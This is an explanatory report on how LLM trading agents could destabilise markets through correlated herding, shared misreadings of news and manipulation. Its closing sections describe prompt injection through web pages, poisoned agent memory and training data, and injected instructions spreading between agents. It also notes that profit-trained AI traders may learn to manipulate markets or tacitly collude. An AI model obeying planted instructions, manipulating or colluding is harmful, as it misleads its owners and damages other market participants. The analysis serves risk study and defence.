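Herding means that many traders take the same side of a market at the same time. Traders can herd without copying each other. If a thousand portfolio agents run on the same LLM and read the same downgrade one morning, many of them may sell because they reason in the same way. This can happen even if each agent follows its instructions correctly and has no information about the others.

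Three other patterns produce similar price movements but have different causes. In an information cascade, traders set aside what they know and copy earlier traders. When traders have the same holdings, a fall in price causes losses for all of them and may force them to sell regardless of their view of the news, as happened to quantitative funds in August 2007. In collusion, traders coordinate, or learn to avoid competing, to profit at the expense of others.

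The right remedy depends on why agents herd. Hiding agents' trades from each other would weaken a cascade, in which agents copy one another, but it would not stop agents that reason alike from making the same trades. Shared reasoning can also lead to crowded holdings, because agents that reason alike for months will gradually buy the same shares, and a later fall in price then hits all of them at once.

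### The arithmetic of correlated orders

Suppose that *N* agents each place one order of the same size, and that each is equally likely to buy or sell. The correlation *ρ* between two agents is 0 if their choices are unrelated and 1 if they always choose the same side. The variance of the total, which measures how far it tends to stray from zero, is

*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*.

The first *N* in the variance comes from each agent's own randomness, and the rest comes from correlation between pairs of agents. Because 1,000 agents form 999,000 ordered pairs, even a weak correlation soon outweighs the agents' individual randomness. The square root of the variance is the typical size of the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

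| Correlation between agents | How often two agents agree | Typical imbalance among 1,000 orders | Number of independent agents with the same relative swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 318 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 707 | 2 |

If each agent is equally likely to buy or sell, a correlation of 0.1 means that two agents make the same choice 55% of the time instead of 50%. Yet among 1,000 agents, that correlation makes the typical gap between buy and sell orders ten times as large as it would be if they acted independently. Adding more agents barely reduces the gap as a share of all orders. With a million independent agents, the gap would typically be 1,000 orders, or 0.1% of the total, but with a correlation of 0.1 it would be about 316,000 orders, nearly a third of the total.

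An average correlation also doesn't show when agents agree. Agents that choose independently on nine days out of ten and all take the same side on the tenth have an average correlation of exactly 0.1, the same as agents that lean slightly toward the same side every day. Only the first group could cause a crash, but a supervisor could not tell the two groups apart from the average.

### How alike the models are

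Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how far LLMs agree on trades in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Sensible traders should all buy a clearly underpriced asset, so the researchers removed the part of each model's answers that the price gap could explain and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

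The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. Capability, measured by scores on a general knowledge test and ratings from a public site where people compare chatbots, accounted for 47% to 58% of the differences between pairs. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. The variance of this remaining behaviour was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below about 0.010. That implies an average correlation between models of just under a half, close to the value in the bottom row of the table.

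The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them. The models ranged from a very small Llama model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not include the strongest systems of late 2026. If the trend continues, those systems would agree with each other even more.

It is still unclear why better models agree more. One possible cause is preference optimisation, a training stage in which developers tune a model towards the answers people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tests this on markets where agents bet on future events. The correlation among agents running the same model was 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Preference optimisation raised the correlation by 0.24 in a small version of an open model and by 0.28 in a larger one, compared with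 the same versions without it.

AI models also agree in their recommendations on real shares. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US shares, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. When all three rated the same share, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. They were therefore nearly always right or wrong together. The correlation of their errors was 0.96, so three models gave barely more information than one.

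These models agreed on buying, however. The period included the autumn sell-off, in which Nvidia's shares lost 47% between 7 October and 20 November, yet only 20 of Claude's 1,109 calls were to sell. Zhang overstates the agreement by leaving out days on which a model advised holding, and DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls. Still, the results are some evidence against the idea that LLMs would panic together. A more plausible danger is that their steady optimism could slowly push up the same shares in many portfolios and leave the owners with the same losses.

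### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Copying other traders is a different behaviour, and economists can test it in the laboratory. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), first released in September 2025, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran on 32 finance professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and states what they would do for either signal.

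The game has two versions. In one, everybody knows that the asset's value has changed. In the other, the value changes only 15% of the time, and the dealer who sets prices can't tell whether trades carry information, so prices adjust slowly. Hansen and Lee ran 32 AI agents through four sessions of eight rounds, using two versions of Claude, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Average of the four LLMs | Range across the LLMs |
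|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the private signal, change certain | 46% | 61% | 37–98% |
| Follow the private signal, change uncertain | 51% | 97% | 89–100% |
| Cascade trading, change certain | 19% | 9% | 0–18% |
| Cascade trading, change uncertain | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Cascade trading here means placing the same order regardless of the signal. In these runs, the LLMs always traded against the majority when they did this, so they never herded in the ordinary sense.

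The AI traders avoided herding partly by ignoring useful evidence. In one round, the price stood at 62 after a buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy and buy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 on average with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it chose to buy with a good signal and sell with a bad one. But the earlier trades suggested that most other traders had received good signals. Including that evidence, the asset was worth 96 on average with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying had a positive expected profit with either signal.

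When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, cascade trading rose from 0% to 59% of decisions, and most of it was profitable herding. The agents' average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Investment firms would have the same reason to tune their agents this way, so the low figures for untuned models are weak evidence about the agents firms will use. The models tested were also older than those of late 2026.

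LLMs copy the crowd's view more readily when it is given to them as text. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested how far models adopt analysts' share ratings in their input, including fake ones. The average herding score for fake ratings was about 30%, with models ranging from 10% to 60%.

### Why both results can hold

Ross and colleagues found that models given the same information acted alike, while Hansen and Lee found that agents given different information rarely copied one another. Agents that rely on their own signals will look independent in an experiment where those signals differ, but they will take the same side of the market if they all receive the same signal.

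Two traders who always follow separate signals, each right 70% of the time, agree in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), a correlation of 0.16. This small correlation is useful because it comes from both signals tending to be right. If the two traders follow the same signal, the correlation is 1, even though neither has copied anyone.

The result in a real market therefore depends on how much private information the agents have. Portfolio agents read largely the same company filings, news and prices, but each firm also has its own research and knowledge of its clients. Economists use the term "spurious herding" when traders act alike because they have the same information, not because they are following each other. Their sell orders still reach the market.

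Nobody has settled which behaviour dominates in live trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, found no study that applied the standard measures of market herding to live AI agents.

### When agreement steadies prices and when it doesn't

Shared reasoning can make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were LLMs and the rest placed random orders. The price stayed closer to the true value as the proportion of LLMs rose. When every trader was an LLM, the average gap was only 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Agreement helped because the agents had a good estimate of the value and acted on it quickly.

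The same agents pushed prices far from the true value when they shared bad information. In another run, each agent read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were LLMs, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Volatility rose with the share of LLM traders whether the commentary was misleading or harmless, though for two of the three models it rose less when the commentary was harmless.

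*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which wider use of LLMs first makes prices more accurate, then less accurate as shared errors build up. The paper also uses ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment and finds that prices adjusted to news more slowly during them, which suggests that LLMs do improve pricing at present levels of use. According to the broker Interactive Brokers, Xiaoxue He uses similar outages in a 2026 preprint to argue that ChatGPT makes small investors' beliefs and trades more alike. The two findings are compatible, since investors who understand the news faster may also understand it in the same way.

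The largest public record of AI agents trading with real money comes from cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 customer-funded accounts, all run by one model, Qwen3-235B. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends only on their popularity. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose from 30% to 47%.

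Sales were less uniform. The researchers counted 3,878 "sell cascades", but a cascade required only that at least ten agents, or 0.3% of those active, sell within ten minutes. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling. The agents were all customers of a single platform that offered very few things to buy, so they had less room to differ than portfolio managers have. Total trading came to only about $20 million.

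### How herding adds to the worst losses

Most agreement between traders does no harm on an ordinary day, so Nagaraj and Lee (2026) focus on the worst days in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, and Lee also co-wrote the herding experiment. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which is the usual yardstick for banks' trading losses.

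Suppose a large group of agents share a base model, the general-purpose model underneath each agent. Each agent has its own losses, which average out to zero across the group, plus a loss from any fault in the shared model. If such a fault occurs on 1% of days and costs each agent 100, the average loss per agent is 1 a day. The expected shortfall, meaning the average loss over the worst 5% of days, is 20 per agent, because the fault occurs on one in five of those days. It stays at 20 whether there are a hundred agents or a million.

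Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents react to each other. Each agent's loss grows by a fraction *λ* of its peers' average loss, which multiplies the group's average by 1/(1 − *λ*). At *λ* = 0.5 every loss doubles, including the shared one. If the agents share no fault, a constant *λ* raises the ordinary level of losses but creates no extra risk of a disastrous day.

Herding adds to the tail of losses, the rare outcomes far worse than average, if agents defer to their peers more when markets are in trouble. Suppose each agent has an average loss of 1 from its own mistakes, ignores the others on 99% of days, and copies them with *λ* = 0.75 on the remaining 1%. On those days the average loss is 4, since 4 = 1 + 0.75 × 4. The overall average is 1.03 and the expected shortfall at the 5% level is 1.6. Adding agents or giving each one a different model does not close this gap, because the agents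 still defer more on the same days.

The result holds whether or not copying is sensible for each agent, which matters because the profit-seeking agents in the laboratory herded precisely when herding was profitable. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that *λ* rises under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture and no experiment has tested. Their parameters and the numbers used here are illustrative.

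### A sell-off hour by hour

This hypothetical day shows how much money and how much agreement among agents a crisis would need. Suppose 1,000 portfolio agents at asset managers, brokers and wealth advisers each manage $1 billion. They run on three base models, and each agent may trade up to $50 million a day without approval. When every agent trades its full limit, the typical imbalance between buy and sell orders is $1.6 billion if the agents are independent, $16 billion at a correlation of 0.1 and $35 billion at 0.5.

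At 7 am in New York, a rating agency downgrades a large cloud computing company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres. Share index futures fall 1.5%. Most of the portfolios hold the same AI-related shares because the three models have recommended them for months.

Between 7 am and the market open at 9:30, the agents read the downgrade and the first news reports about it. Their owners have given them goals such as "protect capital" or "avoid large losses". The models interpret these goals in much the same way, and 800 agents decide to sell while 200 decide to buy. Net sell orders total $30 billion, well within the typical range for a correlation of 0.5. That is more than half of what Goldman Sachs estimates trend-following funds sold in one month of autumn 2026.

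In the first hour of trading, fixed-rule algorithms feed these orders into the market. Because the orders are concentrated in a few dozen companies, those shares fall 6% and the index falls 3%. Investors with cash could stop the decline by buying if they judge the downgrade unimportant. But they may wait, because they see heavy selling and don't know how much more is coming.

By 11 am, volatility has risen above the limits set for many of the portfolios, so their agents must sell even if their models' forecasts for the shares are still good. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) lists such correlated exits, in which many stop-loss orders (automatic sales at a set price) trigger at the same time, among the plausible dangers of agents built on similar models. Some of the 200 buyers also start selling, either because they have hit their own limits or because their owners tuned them to learn from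 other people's trades.

In the early afternoon, the losses trigger margin calls at hedge funds that own the same shares and have borrowed money. The funds sell whatever they can sell quickly, including government bonds. The index is now down 7%, and trading halts for fifteen minutes. During the halt, the agents read the same news again and mostly reach the same conclusion. The halt is more useful to people, who can cancel waiting orders or arrange money to buy.

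Before the close, leveraged ETFs sell to bring their exposure back to its target, as the Korean funds had to. That evening, agents with access to round-the-clock markets keep selling perpetual futures, while lenders decide whether to renew the short-term loans that hedge funds have taken out against government bonds. If the lenders renew the loans, the losses fall mainly on shareholders, but if they refuse, the funds have to sell bonds in the morning and the selling spreads from the stock market to the government bond market.

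### The five conditions applied to that day

The $1 trillion total is the least realistic assumption. To reach it, Robinhood's 150,000 customers with connected agents would each need to entrust about $6.7 million to an agent. The Bank of England's survey found broadly autonomous agents at only two firms, and Gong expects agents to serve mainly as supervised assistants in the near term. But staff approval only partly protects against herding. If a thousand managers read similar recommendations and usually accept them, their trades will be correlated even though a person approves each one.

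Evidence that agents respond alike is much stronger, but it doesn't show that they would sell. Ross and colleagues found a correlation high enough for the scenario, but in an artificial setting. The LLMs that Zhang followed kept recommending shares as prices fell. In the scenario, a large group of agents that kept buying would have cushioned the fall in prices, at least until their owners' limits forced them out of the market.

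LLM agents take seconds or minutes to read and reason, so they are slower than the trading firms in the 2010 flash crash. A fifteen-minute trading halt is longer than they need to make a decision, but it can't stop them from reaching the same decision again. Government bonds and cryptocurrency platforms have no such halt. The agents' speed would matter most in the hours before the market opens, when they could commit to selling before many of the people responsible for them had started work.

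Whether leveraged institutions would take the losses depends on when they occur. By late November 2026, hedge funds had already cut much of their leverage. Agents can also use leverage themselves. Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 closed positions in a second group of trading agents, most of which used simulated money at live prices. The median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets, but the share of positions that ended in forced closure rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth of cases to 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. Such agents would be forced to sell when the market was least able to absorb the sales.

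Central banks have little reason to respond to a fall in share prices that leaves lenders unharmed. The decision would be harder the next morning, when funds may start selling government bonds. In 2022, the Bank of England could step in within days because it already knew which funds were in trouble. In this scenario, the first sellers would be a thousand separate accounts at many firms, and officials would need time to discover that three models were directing them. This condition would be partly met, but only after the selling had spread beyond shares.

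Shared models could plausibly cause a sharp fall in a group of stocks today. A financial crisis would require agents to control far more money than they do now, and borrowers to already hold the same assets.

### How much different prompts, data and mandates help

In practice, traders' AI agents differ from one another. A pension fund and a day trader, for example, give their agents different instructions, data and starting portfolios. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, has suggested that AI systems with different architectures may also draw different conclusions from the same public information. If so, the agents' decisions would be less correlated in practice than in experiments that give every model the same page of information.

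Using several base models may reduce herding only modestly. If 1,000 agents run on a single model, with the correlation of 0.70 measured in the prediction markets, their typical imbalance is 837 orders. Spreading them equally over three models whose decisions were uncorrelated would reduce this to 483. But if agents on different models still have a correlation of 0.48, as the results of Ross and colleagues imply, the imbalance falls only to 744. This estimate is rough because the two correlations come from different kinds of decision. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of 15 LLMs in experimental asset markets, also found that prices could swing widely in groups that mixed different models, even without an outside shock.

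The effect of instructions on agents' behaviour can vary widely. Hansen and Lee told their agents to act as various characters, such as a professional trader or an automated adviser. The share of decisions that followed the private signal ranged from 54% to 90%, though none of these characters herded. The advice on maximising profit had a far larger effect. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared 16 agents told to follow the majority with 16 given no such instruction. The instruction made little difference for most of the models tested, and only agents running on Qwen clearly switched to the majority's trading style earlier. Varying the prompts therefore makes agents' trading more diverse only when the wording affects what drives their decisions.

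There is better evidence that mandates and settings can make agents behave differently. In the second group that Barton and colleagues studied, owners used a slider to set their agents' appetite for risk, and lasting differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage. But the platform also reduced this variety by showing every agent the same list of nine assets with the largest gains, losses and trading volumes. Assets on the list made up 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% if agents had picked at random. Thousands of owners with different goals can therefore end up in the same trade because their agents see the same list.

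Competition may not be enough to make AI agents choose different strategies, even though a popular strategy earns less. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with a game in which 11 agents repeatedly chose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side won. A single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than ten running the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When six of the 11 ran the stronger model, they did worse than the others because they tended to pick the same side. Giving each agent a private random number to help it choose differently made their choices less correlated in some cases, but few agents used the number and the stronger model's advantage did not return. The game was small and used only one pair of models.

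Partly reducing the correlation between agents' orders gives limited protection, because the typical imbalance between buy and sell orders is roughly proportional to the square root of the correlation. Cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the typical imbalance among 1,000 agents from 707 orders to 318. The correlation would have to fall to 0.003 to bring the imbalance down to 64, twice the level for independent agents.

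Herding may depend as much on what agents own and when they must act as on how they reason. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, agents began with identical portfolios and reached their limits on cash and holdings at about the same time, whichever model they ran on. Firms that use AI from different suppliers but hold the same shares under the same risk limits would also reach those limits at about the same time.

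## AI systems that misread the same news in the same way

Correlated misreading happens when several AI systems draw the same false conclusion from one text or image and trade on it. For example, a bank may announce that it has drawn on a central bank facility to test it, and a thousand agents may conclude that the bank has run out of cash. The agents then sell at the same time, as they would if the bank were in trouble.

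When agents agree on a correct reading, the price moves quickly to about the right level. After a shared misreading, the price has to come back, and anyone who had to sell in the meantime keeps the loss. Deception is a separate problem because someone intends the reader to be wrong. For example, after members of a Reddit forum planted fake stories, DuckDuckGo's chatbot reported in June 2026 that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). A careful reader can often avoid a misreading from the text alone but may be unable to detect a good forgery. Real episodes often involve both problems, since newsrooms and programs pass on forged messages without knowing they are false.

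### False news that moved prices

On 8 September 2008, shares in United Airlines' parent company lost three quarters of their value within minutes because of a six-year-old newspaper article. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) describes how the article, about the company's 2002 bankruptcy, had reportedly appeared without a date among the most-viewed business stories on a Florida newspaper's website, where a Google News program indexed it. An employee of a financial information firm, searching for recent bankruptcies, then sent a summary to Bloomberg's professional service at about 10:53 am. The shares, then at $11.85, had touched $3 by 11:00.

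The article gave the company's share price as 97 cents, a clue that it was old, since the shares had opened at about $12 that day. Buyers had already lifted the price to around $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, nine minutes before Bloomberg reported the company's denial. The correction was widely available when trading resumed at 12:30, but the shares did not return until the seventh day to the level that Carvalho and colleagues estimated from the wider market, other airlines and the oil price. They tested several explanations for the delay, including thin trading and fears about banks in the week before Lehman Brothers failed, and found no support for any of them. Shares in four other large US airlines also fell, by 26% to 32% at their worst, although the article had not reported those airlines as bankrupt.

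On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Programs that scan news feeds for large investors treated the message as true, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf*. In three minutes, traders exchanged more than 620,000 E-mini contracts, about eight times the size of the order that set off the 2010 flash crash. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) also quotes a gold trader who withdrew all his bids and offers as soon as the price behaved oddly.

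Ten years later, on 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts falsely claimed that a picture of smoke beside a building showed an explosion at the Pentagon. Experts thought the image was likely AI-generated (Michigan Public, 2023). The Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge were among the accounts that shared it, according to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*. The S&P 500 dipped, and Treasury bonds and gold rose briefly (Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*).

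The false tariff report of 7 April 2025 began with a real interview. A television interviewer asked the White House adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider a 90-day pause in new tariffs, and Hassett replied that the president would decide what he would decide. According to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025), more than an hour and a half later an X account with about 1,100 followers reported that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China, and an account with over 850,000 followers repeated it. A CNBC employee put the story on screen, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Reuters then published it, citing CNBC.

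By that point, an agent told to check every claim against a second source would have found several sources, all based on one vague remark. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. The report was false when it appeared, but it wasn't a bad guess, which shows how hard it can be to judge whether a reading of political news is right.

In a smaller case in 2025, an AI system made the error itself. The investment site The Motley Fool published an article by its AI system saying that analysts had expected revenue of more than $21 million from Roadzen, an insurance technology company. The actual estimate was $11.4 million and the company had reported $10.9 million, so the article made a slight shortfall look like a large one. Nasdaq's website and AOL also carried the article, according to Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after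 an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data*.

The largest price move on false news in this group in 2026 followed a post from a government account. On 10 March, during the war in the Middle East, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrongly posted that the navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. He later blamed a miscommunication in his department. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) describes traders scrambling to undo bets on a long closure of the strait and does not mention AI. Oil had been falling before the post, so the post caused only part of the drop.

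| False news | Largest move | Correction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 2008 | Shares down 76% | Denial 16 minutes after the low | Down 11.2% at the close |
| AP tweet, 2013 | S&P 500 down about 1% | Denials within minutes | S&P 500 up 1.04% at the close |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | S&P 500 down 0.3% | Denial within about 20 minutes | Quick rebound |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | 8% swing in US shares in about 30 minutes | CNBC correction within about 20 minutes | S&P 500 down 0.2% at the close |
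| Roadzen article, 2025 | Shares down 10.2% that day | The next day | Up 11.5% the following Monday |
| Tanker post, 2026 | US crude down as much as 19% | Post deleted within minutes | White House denial the same day |

The table's figures for the tariff episode come from Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) and the fact-checking site PolitiFact. There is no evidence that LLM agents drove the trading in any of the six cases. The cases show that a single false text can move a whole market within minutes, and that by 2013 some automated traders were already acting on news without checking it.

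### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies protects against misreadings only if the models go wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice general knowledge question wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

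More accurate models shared more of their errors. The statistical analysis by Kim and colleagues implies that, in the first set, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because two models that answer such a question correctly are counted as making the same mistake. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question.

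In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas other research on human forecasters typically finds 0.1 to 0.3. An outcome that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of any such correlation doesn't come from shared reasoning. The gap between models and people is therefore better evidence of shared reasoning than the 0.77 alone, though the human figures come from different questions.

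All three models also put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If current models have the same bias, they would give too much credence to rumours that a bank will fail or a minister will resign. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people's forecasts on Metaculus, but the sample was too small to rule this out, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled.

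Most research on how AI models read financial documents has scored them one at a time. *FinanceBench* (Islam and colleagues, 2023) asked questions about US companies' filings. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered 81% of 150 questions wrongly or not at all when it relied on a search tool to find the right passages, but it got nearly four in five right when given the long filing directly. In *Trillion Dollar Words* (2023), Shah, Paturi and Chava sorted sentences from Federal Reserve speeches, minutes and press conferences by whether they pointed towards higher interest rates, lower rates or neither. ChatGPT matched the human labels less often than a much smaller model trained for the task. Early results with headlines were better. Lopez-Lira and Tang found in 2023 that ChatGPT's ratings of company news helped to predict the next day's share prices.

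Models have improved a great deal since then, so these error rates don't indicate how often an agent misreads a filing in late 2026. They also don't show whether different models misread the same filing. The *FinanceBench* result is still useful because so many of the errors came from finding the wrong text rather than misunderstanding the right one. Finding the wrong text also caused the fall in United's shares. If newer models make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain, shared misreadings would become rarer, but each would involve more agents.

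In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, the misleading comments that drove prices off course also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate of the asset's value. An agent that cut the true value of 120 by 25% to 30% got 84 to 90, which was below the price of about 100, so it sold an asset it should have bought. When all the traders were LLMs, every order was in the right direction if the comments were harmless. With the misleading comments, the share of correct orders fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the agents were partly following an instruction, the experiment is weaker evidence about genuine misreading.

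### From an ambiguous notice to forced selling

Suppose bond yields have been rising all week and investors are nervous about banks. A large bank publishes a notice that it has drawn on a central bank facility as part of its liquidity planning. The notice is routine, but a bank in trouble might use the same words. Most AI agents would ignore it on a quiet day, but after reading a week of worried headlines, many conclude that the bank can no longer borrow elsewhere. They sell, and the bank's shares fall 4% in ten minutes.

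Other agents were less sure and put the chance of real trouble at 20%, or odds of one to four. They now see the price fall. If they think such a fall is four times as likely when the bank is in trouble as when it is not, the odds become even and the probability rises to 50%. A second such fall raises it to 80%. But the sellers had only read the same notice and would have sold whether or not the bank was in trouble, so the falls are not evidence of trouble and the probability should have stayed at 20%. Raising it would be sound if the sellers knew something new.

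Reporters, and programs that write market summaries, attribute the fall in the shares to fears about the bank's cash. Agents treat these stories as further sources, as people did with the tariff rumour. Whether this loop starts depends on how firms set up their agents. In the laboratory, Hansen and Lee's agents mostly ignored other people's trades until the researchers told them how to maximise profit, so the danger is greatest among agents tuned to learn from prices.

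For a bank, a false belief can become true. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, express the choice between staying and running as a formula. An investor who runs gets nothing and loses nothing. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis, so it is worthwhile only while the investor believes the probability of a crisis is below

1 − *c*/*b*.

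If the payoff is four times the cost, that limit is 75%. The agents above stay after the first fall and run after the second. In the model, a crisis occurs when the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, so a sound bank can fail if enough investors make the same mistake.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes shared misreadings of news more likely because AI systems rely heavily on the same public information. They expect AI to be least reliable in a crisis, since each crisis differs from those in past data. They did not fit their theoretical model to market records. LLMs are trained on many accounts of past bank failures, which may help them recognise a routine notice or may make them too quick to predict another collapse like that of Lehman Brothers.

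### Corrections and bargain hunters

Most false news stops moving prices when someone who knows the facts denies it. A fire department can look at the Pentagon, and the White House can say whether the president is injured. A bank's denial that it is short of cash is less convincing, since a bank in trouble would deny it too. A denial from the central bank would be more convincing, but officials may need hours to check the bank's cash, and they may not want to discuss one bank in public.

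AI agents could also speed up corrections. A good LLM would probably notice the 97-cent share price in the United article, or look for the original interview before trading on the tariff rumour. An agent can also read a denial as soon as it is published. Many of the mistakes in the table came from haste, and an agent can check more in a few seconds than a trader can. But how much it checks depends on its owner, who may want it to trade first.

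Traders who recognise the error can also end a fall by buying. Such buying lifted United's shares from $3 to about $8 before any denial reached the news. But buying is risky even for traders who are right. Shleifer and Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that investors who trade with other people's money may have to give up a correct bet if the price first moves further against them. Other traders withdraw until they know what is going on, as the gold trader did in 2013. A fund that relies on the same models as the sellers may not notice the error. The simulated market of Ross and colleagues had no well-informed buyers and no correction, which helps to explain why its errors lasted so long.

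The harm depends on how long the error lasts. The AP tweet distorted prices for minutes, too briefly for most lenders to ask for more collateral. United's shares were still down 11% at the close on the day of the false bankruptcy report, so a lender that valued them at the closing price would have had reason to demand cash from anyone who had borrowed against them. If the fall forces leveraged funds to sell, correcting the error later does not restore their holdings.

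Of the five conditions for a crisis, agents' control of money is again the weakest, because few firms let them trade freely. There is strong evidence that models make the same errors on general questions, but little that they do so on financial news. Trading is already fast enough, since prices fell in 2008 and 2013 before anyone could correct the story. The last two conditions depend on what the agents misread. A false report of an explosion doesn't change banks' finances, so prices can recover as soon as the truth is out. A false report about a bank can lead its lenders to withdraw their money, and the central bank would then have to decide whether to lend to that bank before establishing that the report was wrong.

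## Manipulation and collusion in markets with AI traders

Market manipulation means misleading other traders about supply, demand or value and profiting from their reaction. A person can manipulate an AI trader by feeding it false information. An AI trader can also manipulate a market itself if its training rewards profit and misleading others is profitable. Rival AI traders can learn to collude without being told to and without deceiving anyone.

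### How outsiders can mislead a trading agent

A trading agent acts on what it reads, so an attacker can change its trades without breaking into the firm that runs it. One method is spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them. A program that watches the order book may mistake these orders for real demand. Another method is fabricated news, which works on any agent that reads text. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a security review of LLM trading agents, note that filters for malicious text tend to miss a fake headline because it contains only a plausible claim.

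Other text contains commands. An LLM receives its owner's instructions and the web pages it looks up as one stream of text, and it sometimes obeys a command on a page as if its owner had given it. In tests of general-purpose agents that Wang and Saxena cite, hidden instructions worked in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents tested were not trading, and a firm's own controls could lower these rates.

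Corrupted data can do damage for longer. Some agents keep notes on past trades and reuse them, so one false note can bias many decisions, and the resulting losses look like ordinary bad luck. Corrupted training data is even harder to notice. In a medical experiment, researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with misinformation. The model then made more medical errors but scored as well as an uncorrupted model on standard tests.

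A weakness in a shared component can affect every firm that uses it. Two banks with different staff and risk limits may license the same model, subscribe to the same news service and build on the same free software. An attacker who can mislead that model at one bank can probably mislead it at the other. Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 used news and 12 ran on models from the GPT-4 family, according to their papers. Some builders have since moved to newer models, but they still have few to choose from.

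A misled agent can also mislead others that read what it writes. Wang and Saxena model this as an epidemic. They multiply the number of agents that read each message by the chance that a reader obeys the hidden instruction and repeats it. If the result is above 1, the instruction can keep spreading. With a 10.7% chance, ten readers per message would be enough. The number needed is probably higher, because the 10.7% measures only how often an agent obeys, not how often it also repeats the instruction. Harm can also spread through falling prices without any hidden instruction, as in the earlier example of the misread bank notice.

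### What the security review tested

Wang and Saxena first checked which safeguards the 15 designs contain. No paper described an emergency stop that works without waiting for the LLM to answer. None described both recording where each news item came from and checking it against a second source. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

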